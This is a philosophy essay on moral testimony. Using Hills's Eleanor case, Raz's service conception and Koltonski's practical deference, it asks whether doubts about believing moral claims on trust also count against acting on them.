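# Moral Testimony in Belief and in Action: Whether Doubts About Believing Moral Claims on Trust Extend to Acting on Them

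## Moral testimony, and relying on it in belief or in action

Moral testimony is a statement that an act, policy or trait is right, wrong, good or bad, offered for others to take on trust. People routinely take factual statements on trust, from timetables to medical diagnoses, and philosophers mostly see nothing wrong with learning this way. Many of them suspect that moral statements are different. They disagree about whether this suspicion is sound, and it is often unclear whether it concerns believing moral testimony or acting on it.

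The standard example comes from Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Eleanor likes meat and has never given it up, but it has lately occurred to her that eating it might be morally questionable. She doesn't work through the question herself. Instead she asks a friend, who says that it is wrong, and Eleanor believes her, knowing her to be honest and reliable as a rule.

Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, replaces the friend with a phone app. He relies on Google Maps to find his way around New York and sees no harm in doing so. He then imagines Google Morals, an app that answers moral questions just as promptly, such as whether the pleasure of a steak outweighs the suffering of the animal, or whether to push a man in front of a trolley to save five others. Howell assumes that moral claims can be objectively true, that some people know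 many of these truths, and that we know the app is reliable. Using it still seems to him a bad way to form moral beliefs.

Part of the unease about moral testimony concerns the reasons people give for their beliefs. We are satisfied if a woman says she believes it is raining because a colleague told her so, but, as Curtis points out in *Moral Testimony*, we want to hear more if she gives the same reason for believing that eating meat is wrong. Jones and Schroeter (2014) describe the impression that a person who needs to take someone's word for this has not met her responsibilities as a moral agent. We don't think worse of a visitor for not knowing the way from New York to Boston, but Howell remarks that if a grown man had to ask whether suffering is wrong, we would suspect that he lacked more than a piece of information.

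The unease about moral testimony may come partly from people trusting moral informants less than map-makers, but this explanation fits it rather badly. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, observes that someone who declines to take moral testimony on trust often thinks she ought to work the matter out herself, and general doubts about moral judgment would count against her own judgment as much as against her friend's. Howell gives a similar case. A man with amnesia who discovers that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie should probably go on believing it. But if a man has forgotten his values and discovers that he used to believe abortion was wrong, it would be odd for him to readopt the belief for that reason. Nobody is trying to manipulate him, and he may have no particular reason to think he was a poor judge before.

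### What counts as deference

Moral deference is relying on another person's moral judgment because it is theirs, without grasping the reasons for it oneself. For Howell, whether someone is deferring depends on what sustains the belief, whatever first prompted it. Suppose Eleanor's friend had described how pigs live on a factory farm, and Eleanor had seen for herself why that is a reason not to buy bacon. She would not be deferring, because she would hold her belief for that reason. A rough test is to imagine the friend ringing the next morning to say that she had been joking. If Eleanor had deferred, she would have no more reason to hold the belief than before they spoke, but if she had seen the reasons herself, she could keep it.

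Hills draws much the same line between "advice" and "testimony". A person who takes moral advice weighs what she hears and uses it to guide her own reflection, and Hills does not object to this. A person who takes testimony satisfies herself that the speaker is reliable and then simply believes what she hears. Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, thinks this line is in the wrong place. In one of her everyday examples, a girl called Susan cannot tell whether her friends are teasing a new classmate or bullying her, worries that loyalty may be biasing her view, and asks someone else she trusts. Sliwa argues that Susan may need to avoid reflecting further afterwards, since the bias that led her to seek advice could help her reason her way out of following it. Ordinary factual testimony, meanwhile, can call for plenty of scrutiny. For example, a patient should not simply believe a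 trusted doctor who recommends a spoonful of cyanide for a headache. Sliwa concludes that moral advice is just moral testimony about practical questions.

She seems right that the everyday word "advice" covers both things, and that many people who take moral advice are deferring. But Hills's distinction does not depend on the word. After the conversation, Susan may see for herself why the pranks are cruel. If instead she thinks they are cruel only because the person she asked thinks so, she is deferring, and the two philosophers disagree about whether anything is wrong with that.

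Some moral deference is really deference about non-moral facts. Moral deference is pure when it doesn't depend on the other person's better knowledge of those facts. Hills also calls testimony pure when the speaker gives a moral verdict, such as "it is wrong to eat animals", without reasons. Howell makes finer distinctions between kinds of moral deference, on a scale from harmless to alarming.

Empirical deference is the least troubling kind. A person might accept someone else's verdict on eating meat because the other person knows the science of which animals can suffer, or has worked out how abstaining affects the market. Howell sees little wrong with this, except perhaps when the stakes are so high that one ought to check the facts oneself.

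Derivative deference draws on values the person already has. Howell imagines a man whose parents want to know whether he thinks they brought him up well, and who asks his priest whether he may lie to them. The man believes that he should not lie and that he should honour his father and mother, but he cannot tell which consideration prevails. The priest has had more practice at weighing such considerations, and in effect weighs the man's own values for him. In less clear versions, the man may know that the priest is applying the man's values but not know which ones, or may not know that the values are his at all.

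In foundational deference, a person adopts a new value that does not follow from any she already held. Howell gives the example of Urkel, a trained ethicist who can work out what any set of moral principles implies but has no moral intuitions. Urkel has to ask Google whether causing unnecessary pain is bad.

Hills's description of Eleanor leaves open where she falls on this scale. If the friend knows about farming and Eleanor does not, the deference is largely empirical and much of the unease should go away. If Eleanor already hates cruelty and the friend is better at recognising it, the deference is derivative. It is foundational only if Eleanor used to think that animals did not matter morally and now thinks they do because her friend says so. Readers who react differently to Eleanor may be assuming different details about her.

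### Pessimists and optimists

Pessimism is the view that pure moral deference by a mature adult is objectionable in a way that relying on factual testimony is not. The view is limited to mature adults because almost everyone accepts that children may defer. Howell adds sociopaths and emergencies to the exceptions, and Hills adds adults who have good reason to think their own judgment is biased or flawed. Most pessimists are moderate. Crisp (2014), who defends pessimism in *Moral testimony pessimism*, treats it as a claim about what is regrettable *pro tanto*, meaning that other considerations can outweigh it. A moderate pessimist can tell Eleanor to defer and still think that something is lost when she does.

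Optimism is the view that there is no such special objection, or that it is seldom decisive. Sreenivasen (2023) describes a consensus in the literature that accepting moral advice is somehow objectionable, and says that even defenders of moral deference commonly try to explain the stain attached to it. Sliwa is hard to fit into that consensus. She agrees that Eleanor's case looks bad, but attributes this to the controversy over eating meat. Thoughtful, well-informed people disagree about it, so Eleanor cannot expect an arbitrary friend to be right, however reliable that friend is in general. If she had asked a different sensible friend, she might have ended up with the opposite belief. Someone buying a possible Monet is in the same position when art experts disagree, and nobody concludes from this that factual testimony is suspect.

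The dispute continues. In a talk at the Australian National University, *Skepticism about Pure Moral Deference*, McGrath (2026) distinguished three responses to the unease about pure moral deference. Sliwa attributes it to badly chosen cases. Williamson (2025) treats it as a parochial cultural preference for autonomy. McGrath defends it, arguing that pure deference leaves a person unable to do the right thing for the reasons that make it right.

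### Knowledge that is missing and knowledge one may not use

Pessimists about moral testimony need to explain what goes wrong when someone defers. Hopkins (2011), in *How to be a Pessimist about Aesthetic Testimony*, distinguishes two kinds of explanation for the parallel dispute about art. If a friend tells you that a film is excellent, it is unclear whether you have any right to that opinion before you have seen it. On Unavailability accounts, your friend's testimony cannot supply knowledge, while on Unusability accounts it can, but some further norm makes it illegitimate to form a belief by using the knowledge it makes available. The same distinction applies to moral testimony.

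Unavailability is perhaps the more natural explanation to try first, but Hopkins thinks it soon faces problems. A pessimist might say that there is no moral knowledge to pass on because moral judgments are never true. But pessimists also urge people to settle moral questions for themselves, which seems pointless if there is nothing to find out. Or a pessimist might say that people disagree so much that nobody can identify a reliable informant. But the same disagreement gives each of us reason to doubt our own judgment, so the argument would leave us with no moral opinions at all.

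Hopkins also argues directly that knowledge must sometimes be available. Suppose a listener has found an informant's past claims on some topic to be true nearly every time. The informant now makes a new claim, which is true and did not initially strike the listener as improbable. She can infer that the claim is true from the informant's track record, and if inductive reasoning ever yields knowledge, it does so here. Hopkins calls this a Humean argument, after David Hume. Perhaps nobody is ever in quite such a good position, but anyone who feels that even this listener ought not to adopt the belief cannot object that knowledge is unavailable, so the only form of pessimism left to them is unusability.

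That form raises its own puzzle, because belief aims at truth and it is strange for a norm to require someone not to believe something true. Hopkins replies that the norm only requires people to withhold belief, never to believe something for reasons unconnected with its truth. Experts routinely withhold belief in this way. A chemist may rate a colleague's judgment as highly as her own, and may think that his word offers her knowledge, yet she will not adopt his view on a question central to her field until she has worked through the reasoning. Hills reports that Hopkins takes the matching norm in ethics to be a moral one, under which nobody has the right to a moral belief unless they are aware of the reasons why it is true. Hills's own explanation is similar and appeals to the value of understanding why a moral claim is true.

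Curtis says the most common view among philosophers is that moral testimony cannot yield knowledge, but Howell finds few who defend the claim that one cannot come to know moral truths by deference. Howell is probably closer to the truth, because Curtis counts people whose complaint is about understanding among the deniers, and she herself notes that Hills allows moral testimony to produce knowledge sometimes.

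If most pessimists accept that knowledge is available, they object to a particular use of it, and such an objection can be quite narrow. Hopkins considers someone who thinks that you may form an opinion of a film on a friend's word but may not assert it as your own. He finds this view too weak to count as pessimism. It is still coherent, and it restricts asserting what you have heard without restricting believing it.

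### Deferring in belief and deferring in action

People act on what they hear, as well as believing and asserting it. Howell, who admits to a shaky sense of style, might ask his wife which shirt looks best on him and always wear the one she picks, without forming any belief about whether it looks best. He calls this active deference, and contrasts it with doxastic deference, in which a person comes to believe what the other believes. Applied to morality, deference in belief is forming and keeping a moral belief because another person holds it. Deference in action is doing what another person judges right because they judge it so, whether or not one comes to believe it is right.

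In *Why You Ought to Defer*, Pearlman and Williams (2022) similarly distinguish epistemic from actional deference. They argue that people have a prima facie obligation to defer to members of marginalised groups who testify about their own experience of being marginalised. They define actional deference as acting appropriately in response to the testimony. A person could do that precisely because she believes the testimony, whereas Howell's shirt-wearer need not believe anything about the shirt.

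After drawing his distinction, Howell says that active deference is plausibly harmless in matters of taste and wrong in matters of morality, but he then sets it aside to focus on belief. He defines deference as forming and sustaining a belief because someone else believes it, which excludes the man who wears the shirt without forming a belief about it. He objects to deference because beliefs held in this way are cut off from the rest of a person's moral character. He thinks that actions flowing from such beliefs also bypass the agent's virtues, but he locates the fault in the agent and insists that he is not calling the actions immoral or even sub-optimal. He never returns to the person who acts on a verdict without believing it, so he doesn't explain why deference in action would be wrong in the moral case, as he says it seems to be.

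Other writers do not consistently separate believing moral testimony from acting on it. In the original example, Eleanor only forms a belief about eating meat, and Hills does not say whether she acts on it. In 2013, Hills asked whether it is acceptable to put the question about meat to a friend, trust the answer "and act on that basis". *Why you cannot make people better by telling them what is good* (2020) attributes to optimists the view that, other things being equal, we ought to accept trustworthy moral testimony and act in accordance with it, though someone could agree with one part of this view and not the other.

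Taking belief and action separately gives four positions. "Objectionable" here has the moderate sense, in which other considerations may outweigh the objection.

| Deference in belief | Deference in action | What someone with this view would say about Eleanor |
|---|---|---|
| Objectionable | Objectionable | Her friend's word alone is a poor basis both for thinking that meat-eating is wrong and for giving it up. |
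| Objectionable | Not objectionable | She should not adopt the belief on her friend's word, but she may give up meat on it. |
| Not objectionable | Objectionable | She may adopt the belief on her friend's word, but should not let that word settle what she eats. |
| Not objectionable | Not objectionable | She may adopt the belief and give up meat, both on her friend's word. |

The question is whether an objection in the first column commits a pessimist to one in the second. Pessimists who say it does must answer Enoch (2014), who argues in *A Defense Of Moral Deference* that refusing to defer to a more reliable moral judge can be reckless. Those who say it does not are defending the second row of the table. They need it to be possible for Eleanor to treat her friend's verdict as Howell treats his wife's choice of shirt, giving up meat because her friend thinks eating it is wrong, while she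 is still undecided.

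## Acting on a moral verdict without believing it

If Eleanor can give up meat on her friend's word while still undecided, there must be some way of relying on a claim without believing it. The philosophers L. Jonathan Cohen and Michael Bratman described such an attitude in 1992 and called it acceptance. For Cohen, to believe something is to be disposed to feel that it is true. To accept it is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think, whether or not one feels it to be true. A defence lawyer can accept throughout a trial that her client is innocent while privately suspecting that he is guilty. Bratman stresses that people can accept a claim for one purpose and not for another, and can do so for practical reasons. Belief is less flexible, since the lawyer can't believe that her client is innocent only while she is in court, or come to believe it because she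 is offered a larger fee.

Suppose Eleanor's friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor is not convinced. She has heard arguments on both sides and leans slightly towards thinking that it is fine. But her friend has often turned out to be right when they disagreed, and giving up meat would not be hard for her, so she stops eating it. When her brother asks whether he is doing wrong by eating meat, she says she doesn't know. She feels no guilt about having eaten it in the past, and she draws no conclusions about wearing leather. She uses her friend's claim to decide what to eat, but for hardly anything else.

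This is close to Howell's example of wearing the shirt his wife picks. He wears it, but he would find it strange to assert that plaid looks great on plaid if he couldn't see it himself. Acceptance may tend to turn into belief over time, and after ten years of eating lentils Eleanor may find that she is no longer undecided. That would give a pessimist some reason to be careful, but it would not show that she believed her friend at the start.

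### The collapse objection

A critic can grant all this about Eleanor and still argue that she has deferred in belief. The argument runs as follows:

1. Eleanor gives up meat because her friend judges that eating it is wrong, and she does so for moral reasons. She is not trying to please her friend or to avoid a quarrel.
2. Someone who does a thing for moral reasons believes that she ought to do it.
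3. So Eleanor believes that she ought to do as her friend says.
4. This is a moral belief, and she holds it because of what her friend said.
5. So Eleanor has deferred in belief after all, and anyone who objects to deference in belief must object to her deference in action as well.

Step 2 is probably a little too strong. People sometimes do something kind without a settled view about whether they ought to. But Eleanor has changed her habits on purpose, and it would be odd if she had no opinion about why she should.

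Step 4 is more doubtful. If, as before, the friend rang the next morning to say she had been joking, Eleanor would go back to buying bacon. But she would still think that she ought to stop doing something if a reliable friend seriously warns her that it is wrong and stopping would be easy. That belief rests on her own assessment of how good a judge her friend is, how bad it would be to go on eating meat if her friend were right, and how much she would miss it. Eleanor learned from the conversation only that her friend thinks eating meat is wrong, and she heard that for herself. Similarly, a host who learns that a guest is allergic to peanuts comes to believe that she ought not to serve them, and nobody would say that she took a moral belief on trust.

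Dowding (2023), in *Ethical Expertise and Moral Authority*, gives a version of this reply in discussing an example of Enoch's. The narrator tends to support his country's wars when they break out and to be ashamed of this a few weeks later, while his colleague Alon criticises them from the first day. When another war begins, the narrator thinks it justified and Alon thinks it wrong, and the narrator has to cast a deciding vote on funding it. Dowding agrees that he should vote with Alon. But the narrator's only evidence that Alon was right before is that he himself later came to agree, so Dowding thinks the narrator is betting that he will come to agree again. On this view, the narrator trusts Alon to keep a cool head but still decides for himself how good Alon's judgment is.

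The reply does not cover every case, because Eleanor might take her friend's reliability on trust too. Howell points out that we usually rely on testimony about which scientists are reliable, and he thinks we could learn of a moral expert in the same way. If Eleanor's sister told her that this friend was a good judge of right and wrong, Eleanor's belief that she ought to follow the friend would rest partly on her sister's moral judgment. Eleanor also has to judge for herself how bad eating meat would be if it were wrong, and if she relies on her friend for that as well, not much of the assessment is hers.

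Eleanor's case also differs from the host's, because the guest's allergy is not a moral matter, whereas what Eleanor has learned bears on whether eating meat is wrong. If she thinks her friend is usually right about such things, she ought to become more confident that it is wrong, say from 30 to 45 per cent. She may still not believe it, but she has become more confident in a moral claim on her friend's word. Without that increase, she would have no more reason to give up meat than before they spoke.

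A pessimist who wants to let Eleanor act therefore has to concede that moral testimony is evidence, because otherwise he cannot say that she should act on it because her friend is reliable. He can concede this on either of the accounts that Hopkins distinguishes, unavailability or unusability. He also has to narrow his complaint to believing the verdict outright, so that it no longer covers every change of mind about morality that rests on someone's word, or every belief about what one ought to do.

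This narrower complaint is easiest to accept when the adviser is only somewhat more reliable than the person advised. If Eleanor's friend were nearly always right, Eleanor's confidence might rise to 95 per cent, and she would start to look as though she believed her friend and merely declined to say so. The pessimist can reply that Hopkins's chemist could presumably plan an experiment around her colleague's result before she was willing to adopt his view. So high confidence may not amount to the kind of belief that pessimists care about, though they still need to explain what is missing.

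Eleanor is not weak-willed, even though she leans towards thinking that meat is fine and lives as though it were not. Weakness of will, in the usual philosophical sense, is acting against one's own judgment of what one should do, all things considered. Eleanor is acting against her opinion about meat, but not against her judgment about what to do given that this opinion could easily be mistaken. Similarly, a pilot in cloud is not weak-willed if he feels that the plane is level but banks because the instruments show otherwise. Eleanor would be weak-willed if she decided to follow her friend and then ate the bacon because it smelled good.

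This defence relies on step 3 of the collapse objection. If Eleanor did not believe that she ought to do as her friend says, her opinion about meat would be her only view on what to eat, and she would be acting against it. So a pessimist who wants to defend her should admit that she has this moral belief and argue that it is her own.

### Raz on directives and reasons

Joseph Raz's theory of legitimate authority describes how a person can reasonably act on a judgment she disagrees with. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to someone else's. His answer is the service conception, on which authorities are legitimate when they help people do what they already had reason to do. Its main condition, the normal justification thesis, is that a person normally has authority over you if you would conform better to the reasons that already apply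 to you by trying to follow that person's directives than by trying to follow those reasons yourself.

Suppose a fire officer tells you to leave by the east stairs, and you think the west stairs are quicker. On Raz's pre-emption thesis, if she has authority, you should not weigh her order against the shorter distance. Her order replaces considerations like the distance, because weighing them was her job. Raz calls such considerations first-order reasons. A second-order reason is a reason to act, or not to act, on a first-order reason. The officer's order is both a first-order reason to take the east stairs and a second-order reason not to act on certain reasons for going another way. McMyler (2014), in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, stresses that the order excludes only acting on those reasons. You can still think about them, and believe that the west stairs are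 quicker, while you take the east stairs.

Kirby (2017) lays out Raz's limits on this in *The Service Conception*. The authority must be trying to weigh the reasons that apply to the people she directs, so the fire officer's instruction does not bind you if she chose the east stairs to spare the carpet on the west ones. Some matters are exempt because it is more important that people decide them for themselves than that they decide well, plausibly including the choice of a husband or wife. People must also be able to know that the authority is legitimate, because otherwise they could not reliably follow the right one. Placani criticises this last requirement in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*.

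Kirby asks whether people must also believe that the authority meets the conditions for legitimacy, and finds that Raz's writings support both answers. Raz held that reason never justifies giving up the right and duty to act on one's own judgment of what ought to be done, all things considered. Kirby argues that obedience is consistent with this only if people who obey have judged for themselves that the authority is legitimate. But Raz also thought that a government may act on true views about the good life that some of its citizens reject, and Kirby argues that this is possible only if citizens don't have to believe the government is legitimate.

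The belief requirement helps Eleanor. If Kirby is right about what it takes to obey an authority while still relying on one's own judgment, then everyone who does so believes that they ought to do as the authority says. The belief in step 3 would then be an ordinary part of following anyone for good reasons, and wouldn't be evidence that Eleanor has secretly adopted her friend's view of meat.

Her friend's claim that eating meat is wrong, however, is testimony, not a directive. Testimony is evidence that something is true, whereas a directive is a reason to act and need not make anyone more confident of anything. If the fire officer picked the east stairs only so that everyone would go the same way, you would have good reason to use them without having learned that they are the better stairs.

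Raz thinks that expert advice can work like a directive, and that a layman gains from it only if he lets it replace his own assessment of the evidence. McMyler doubts that this is possible on Raz's own account of pre-emption. A person can decide not to act on a reason, and an order can bear on that decision. Reasons for believing a claim bear on whether the claim is true. An expert's word may be very good evidence about that, but McMyler can find nothing in belief that corresponds to deciding not to act on a reason. He tentatively concludes that there are no pre-emptive reasons for belief.

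If that is right, it helps the pessimist who wants to separate belief from action, because Eleanor could set her own arguments aside when deciding what to eat in a way she could not when working out what is true. But it isn't obviously right, because a patient who trusts her doctor's diagnosis over her own hunch seems to stop giving the hunch any weight, both in forming her belief and in taking the pills.

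Eleanor's friend also has no right to be obeyed, but Eleanor can still let her friend's verdict settle what she eats. Linda Zagzebski, to whom McMyler's paper responds, grants that someone might treat a loved one's request as pre-emptive without thinking that the loved one has authority over them. McMyler gives the similar case of a driver who lets a GPS device settle which exit to take. The driver isn't obeying the device and can't shift any responsibility to it for ending up in the wrong place. On the account McMyler prefers, someone who obeys another person does shift part of the responsibility to the person who gave the order.

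### Yielding to someone who may be no more reliable

So far Eleanor's reason for yielding has been that her friend is probably the better judge. Some other reasons for acting on someone's moral judgment don't require becoming more confident that it is right. Koltonski (2016), in *A Good Friend Will Help You Move a Body*, argues that close friends sometimes have a duty to act on each other's judgments, including moral ones, regardless of which friend is more likely to be right. In what he calls practical deference, one acts on the friend's judgment instead of one's own because it is hers, and one may still think she is mistaken.

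He begins with a case in which Subrena has promised to help an acquaintance, Neelam, rehearse for an audition if Neelam needs it. At the weekend Neelam says she does. Subrena thinks Neelam knows the part perfectly well and that more rehearsal might even do harm. She should help anyway, because she promised to let Neelam decide whether help was needed.

In his next case, Rosa has promised nothing, but Clara, who is preparing for the same part, is a close friend. Rosa also thinks more rehearsal would be a mistake, and Koltonski says that she too should help, because the decision is Clara's. It would be condescending to help merely to keep Clara happy. He thinks it would also be condescending, in a subtler way, for Rosa to weigh Clara's interests, including her interest in making her own choices, and help because that interest outweighed the others. Rosa would still be deciding based on her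 own opinion of what is good for Clara.

The duty applies only when the project is the friend's and not one's own, and the friend's judgment is reasonable, meaning that no flaw in her thinking explains the disagreement. When both conditions hold, Koltonski thinks that one may have to help a friend move a body while believing that moving it is wrong, and that one would be justified in helping even if the friend turned out to be mistaken. He does not extend this to a friend who has committed a premeditated murder, since she could not properly care about someone she was trying to make her accomplice.

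Rosa is a clearer example of deference in action than Eleanor. When she picks up the script, she may be just as sure as before that Clara is over-prepared. The only belief a critic can point to is that she ought to let Clara decide, and Koltonski says that Rosa ultimately acts on her own judgment. His argument seems stronger for rehearsals than for acts that may wrong a stranger. Respect for Clara explains why she should have the last word on how she prepares for her own audition. It is less clear why it should give her the last word when a stranger is affected, since the stranger is also owed respect and is not party to the friendship.

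Institutions provide a more familiar reason to yield. Dowding distinguishes content authority from governance authority. A person has the first when others accept what she says because she knows the subject better, and the second because people are better off with someone coordinating or deciding. He argues that bodies dealing with ethical questions have only governance authority. If a hospital's ethics committee turns down a study, the researcher is not allowed to run it, even if she is certain that it would harm nobody. She doesn't have to change her mind, and she can usually appeal. The committee's power comes from its legal and institutional position, and Dowding compares its members to building inspectors and university exam boards.

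Other ethics bodies have less power than this. Government commissions, such as the one the US Congress set up in 1974 on research with human subjects, make recommendations that ministers and legislatures may ignore. Dowding reports that a British statutory committee on animal experiments must have eight doctors or vets among its twelve members, and at least one lawyer, but need not have a philosopher. Commercial firms that advise companies on ethical compliance have expertise mostly in law, professional norms and public relations, and have no special authority over anyone.

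Overall reliability still matters. Dowding says that a coordinator that does not seem to work to people's advantage will lose its authority, and an ethics committee that kept approving harmful experiments would presumably deserve to lose its authority. But the researcher can have a reason to comply without thinking that the committee is right about her study.

It is harder to say how much otherwise wrongful conduct such a reason can justify. *The Weight of Authority in War* (Estlund 2025) considers soldiers ordered to fight in a war they believe is unjust. Estlund defends a version of Massimo Renzo's view, on which an order from a legitimate state can sometimes make it permissible for a soldier to kill when it would otherwise be wrong. He compares the soldier to a jailer who thinks, on the balance of the evidence, that a prisoner is innocent. If the trial was fair, many people feel that the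 jailer should not unlock the cell. But the soldier disagrees with his commanders about whether the war is just, which is a moral question, while the jailer may disagree with the court only about who committed the crime.

On Renzo's view, the duty to obey lapses if the soldier, after proper inquiry, has enough justified confidence that the order is unjust. Estlund thinks the size of the wrong must count too, since nobody should help bring about the collapse of civilisation because he was slightly less confident than the rule required. Many people will also think that only preventing death and injury, or an attacker's responsibility for them, could justify killing. Without claiming to refute them, Estlund says only that the case for authority is neither obvious nor absurd, and that their view has awkward consequences for countries defending themselves against invasion.

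Eleanor cannot appeal to any of this. What she eats is not her friend's project, and her friend does not have the authority of an ethics committee or a commanding officer. If Eleanor has a reason to give up meat on her friend's word, it is that her friend is more likely than she is to be right about whether eating it is wrong. She would have the same reason to believe her friend.

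## The objections to moral belief on testimony, and whether they apply to action

A pessimist who wants to let Eleanor act on her friend's word, but not believe it, needs an objection that counts against believing and not against acting. Pessimists have offered many explanations of what is wrong with moral deference, most of them meant to apply to belief. To test whether each one also applies to action, we can suppose that Eleanor gives up meat on her friend's word but stays undecided about whether eating it is wrong, and ask whether the objection still applies.

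### Understanding, and being answerable for what one does

The most popular explanation is that testimony does not provide moral understanding, which is a grasp of why a moral claim is true. Hills spells this out as a set of abilities. Suppose that eating meat is wrong because it causes animals great suffering for the sake of a small pleasure. Someone who understands this can, in the right circumstances:

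- follow another person's explanation of why eating meat is wrong;
- explain it in her own words;
- conclude that eating meat is wrong, or probably wrong, from the facts about suffering and pleasure;
- draw a similar conclusion from similar facts, for instance about keeping hens in small cages for their eggs;
- give the right explanation, if she already knows that eating meat is wrong;
- give the right explanation for a similar claim, if she already knows that it is true.

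Hills thinks these abilities resemble practical know-how, such as knowing how to swim, which people develop through practice and can't learn from a description alone. Even a friend who explains her reasons may fail to pass on understanding, since Eleanor could learn to say "because the animals suffer" and still have no idea what to think about eggs. Some philosophers reply that understanding why something is true is the same as knowing why it is true, which people can learn from testimony. Hills answers that whether understanding counts as knowledge matters less than how easily one person can pass it to another. Even those who count know-how as a kind of factual knowledge accept that it is hard to pass on by telling.

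A lack of understanding may not be what is wrong with moral deference. Howell imagines Sam, who has written one dissertation defending utilitarianism and another attacking it. Sam can explain what either theory implies about any case but can't choose between them, so he asks Google Morals which is true. If the answer is correct, he seems to have every ability on Hills's list, yet something still seems wrong. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, objects that we happily rely on intuitions we don't understand. People judge different versions of the trolley problem differently, and philosophers have found it very hard to justify the difference, but few of them conclude that we should give up these judgments until someone can explain them.

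Suppose, though, that Hills is right about belief. If Eleanor gives up meat without making up her mind, she doesn't understand why eating it is wrong. But she didn't understand this before the conversation either, so her friend's testimony hasn't taken any understanding away from her. It might still keep her from gaining it later, by making her stop looking for reasons. People tend to stop thinking about questions they have settled, and in this respect Eleanor is better off undecided, because she still wants to know whether her friend is right. Someone who believed the friend might also be curious about the reasons, but the answer would matter less to her.

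Hills values understanding partly because it helps people to judge new cases. Eleanor won't be able to judge eggs or leather, whether or not she believes her friend about meat. Hills also thinks that a virtuous person responds to moral reasons directly, without relying on anyone else's judgment, and that right acts need this to have moral worth. This second objection is already about action. If a shopkeeper gives the right change only because someone told him it was right, Hills thinks his act is right but not morally worthy. She would presumably say the same if he had acted on what he was told without believing it.

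Hills does allow some people to defer, and she describes them deferring about how to act. She compares moral judgement to temperance. A virtuous person would drink one glass of wine and stop. Some people who are not yet temperate should try to do the same, because they will manage it and come closer to being temperate, but others shouldn't try, because they will fail. Similarly, some people should practise judging for themselves, perhaps with a virtuous person's advice. Others would do better to find someone who can tell them how to act, and "to do what they are told". Hills concludes that trusting moral testimony is rarely ideal but not always unacceptable.

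That conclusion goes a little further than her argument, since people can do as they are told without believing that it is right. Hills cites Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to avoiding sexism but bad at recognising it except in blatant cases. Jones thinks Peter should believe women who tell him that certain would-be members of their group are sexist. But he could also vote against admitting these men without making up his mind about them, and this would protect the women just as well. So a pessimist can accept the reason Hills gives for letting people defer, and apply it only to what they do. Even then the concession is limited, because her objection to Peter's deferring in action remains, although other considerations outweigh it. On her view he falls short of virtue in much the same way that a man who never drinks because he can't stop at one glass falls short of temperance.

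Philip Nickel's objection is directly about action. In a 2001 paper, he argued that morality requires people to understand moral claims as well as get them right, and that testimony often provides only correct belief without understanding, which is no basis for morally good action. Fletcher (2016), in *Moral Testimony: Once More with Feeling*, discusses one of Nickel's examples. A friend who is addicted to heroin and alcohol asks the narrator to lend him money for rent. The narrator suspects that a loan would prevent a crisis that might make his friend face his addiction. Unsure what to do, the narrator asks his mother, who tells him to promise the money for when the friend gets his life together.

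Fletcher finds this fairly harmless, because the narrator and his mother probably agree about what matters, and he can treat her verdict as evidence about whether the friend is likely to give up drugs. But suppose she knows no more about that than her son does, and the friend asks why he can't have the money. "My mother says I shouldn't lend it to you" is a poor answer. If anything, it gets worse if the narrator adds that he hasn't decided whether she is right, because the friend may then lose his flat because of a judgment that neither he nor the narrator believes.

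This objection therefore applies in full to a person who acts without believing. Fileva reports that Nickel connects the unease about moral deference with holding people accountable for their actions, and we expect people to justify their actions to us whatever they believe. The best reply is that someone who defers can still offer some justification. The narrator could say that he is too fond of his friend to judge clearly and that his mother has been right about such things before. This is a real reason, and it concerns the friend's own good, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with the loan. How much that matters depends on whether the other person has a claim to a fuller explanation, which the friend plausibly has but Eleanor's butcher does not.

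### Character, feeling and authenticity

Howell thinks deference is a problem for a person's character. A generous woman gives money away, wants to do so, feels good about it and believes that she should, and each of these helps sustain the others. He calls this subjective integration. A belief taken on trust usually comes without the matching desires and feelings. You might believe that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera because a knowledgeable friend says so, and still be bored by it. Howell argues that a person who learns from Google Morals that causing suffering is wrong could likewise fail to care about suffering. By contrast, he admires Ursula, who reliably feels and does the right thing but is bad at explaining why.

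Some of this complaint disappears if the person forms no belief. Eleanor has no conviction about meat, so she can't have one that is cut off from her feelings or at odds with her other moral views. But other parts remain. Howell describes Gary, who wants to do the right thing but doesn't trust his own intuitions, so he asks Google Morals every moral question he faces and does what it says. Gary's actions reflect his wish to get things right, but they don't reflect honesty or kindness, even if he has some. That would still be true if he followed the app without believing it. The man who has to ask whether suffering is wrong also reveals the same gap in his character whatever he does with the answer.

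Howell also worries that deference may prevent virtues from developing. Here, doing as one is told may be better than believing it. He points out that we raise children by encouraging some behaviour and discouraging other behaviour, in the hope that they will acquire the right feelings, rather than by testifying to them about right and wrong. Similarly, an adult might start giving to charity because a friend says he ought to, and find after a year that he likes it. Hills replies to Howell that believing a reliable person might also be the first step towards integrated moral views, and asks why someone should not take it and at least have a true belief in the meantime.

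Since Howell faults the agent and not the act, his objection gives people little reason not to act on testimony. He even allows that the risk of doing something impermissible may almost always outweigh the value of not deferring. At most, his account supports the fairly mild criticism that a person who does the right thing because he was told to has not exercised the virtue the situation called for.

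Fletcher thinks that forming a moral judgment on someone's word is psychologically odd, regardless of how the person then acts. Suppose you are on your way to a boxing match when a reliable friend tells you that the stadium is on 21st Street, and then that it is wrong to watch boxing. You can easily accept the address, but Fletcher thinks the moral claim is harder to accept because moral judgments are closely connected with feelings such as anger, guilt and resentment. We have these feelings in response to what people have done, or seem to have done, and we can't summon them just because a trustworthy person says they would be appropriate. If someone tells you that her cousin did something immoral but is interrupted before she can say what, you may believe her, but you have nothing to be angry about.

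The consequences depend on what moral judgments are. If they consist at least partly of feelings, forming one from testimony alone will be difficult or even impossible. If they are beliefs about which feelings are fitting, you can form one from testimony, but you will probably believe that you should resent someone you don't resent. Fletcher thinks this also explains why it seems odd to take someone's word that a painting is beautiful. Fileva doubts the explanation. A person may be unmoved by a disaster in a distant country and still judge, based on reasons, that it is terrible, and we don't think she has formed her judgment in the wrong way.

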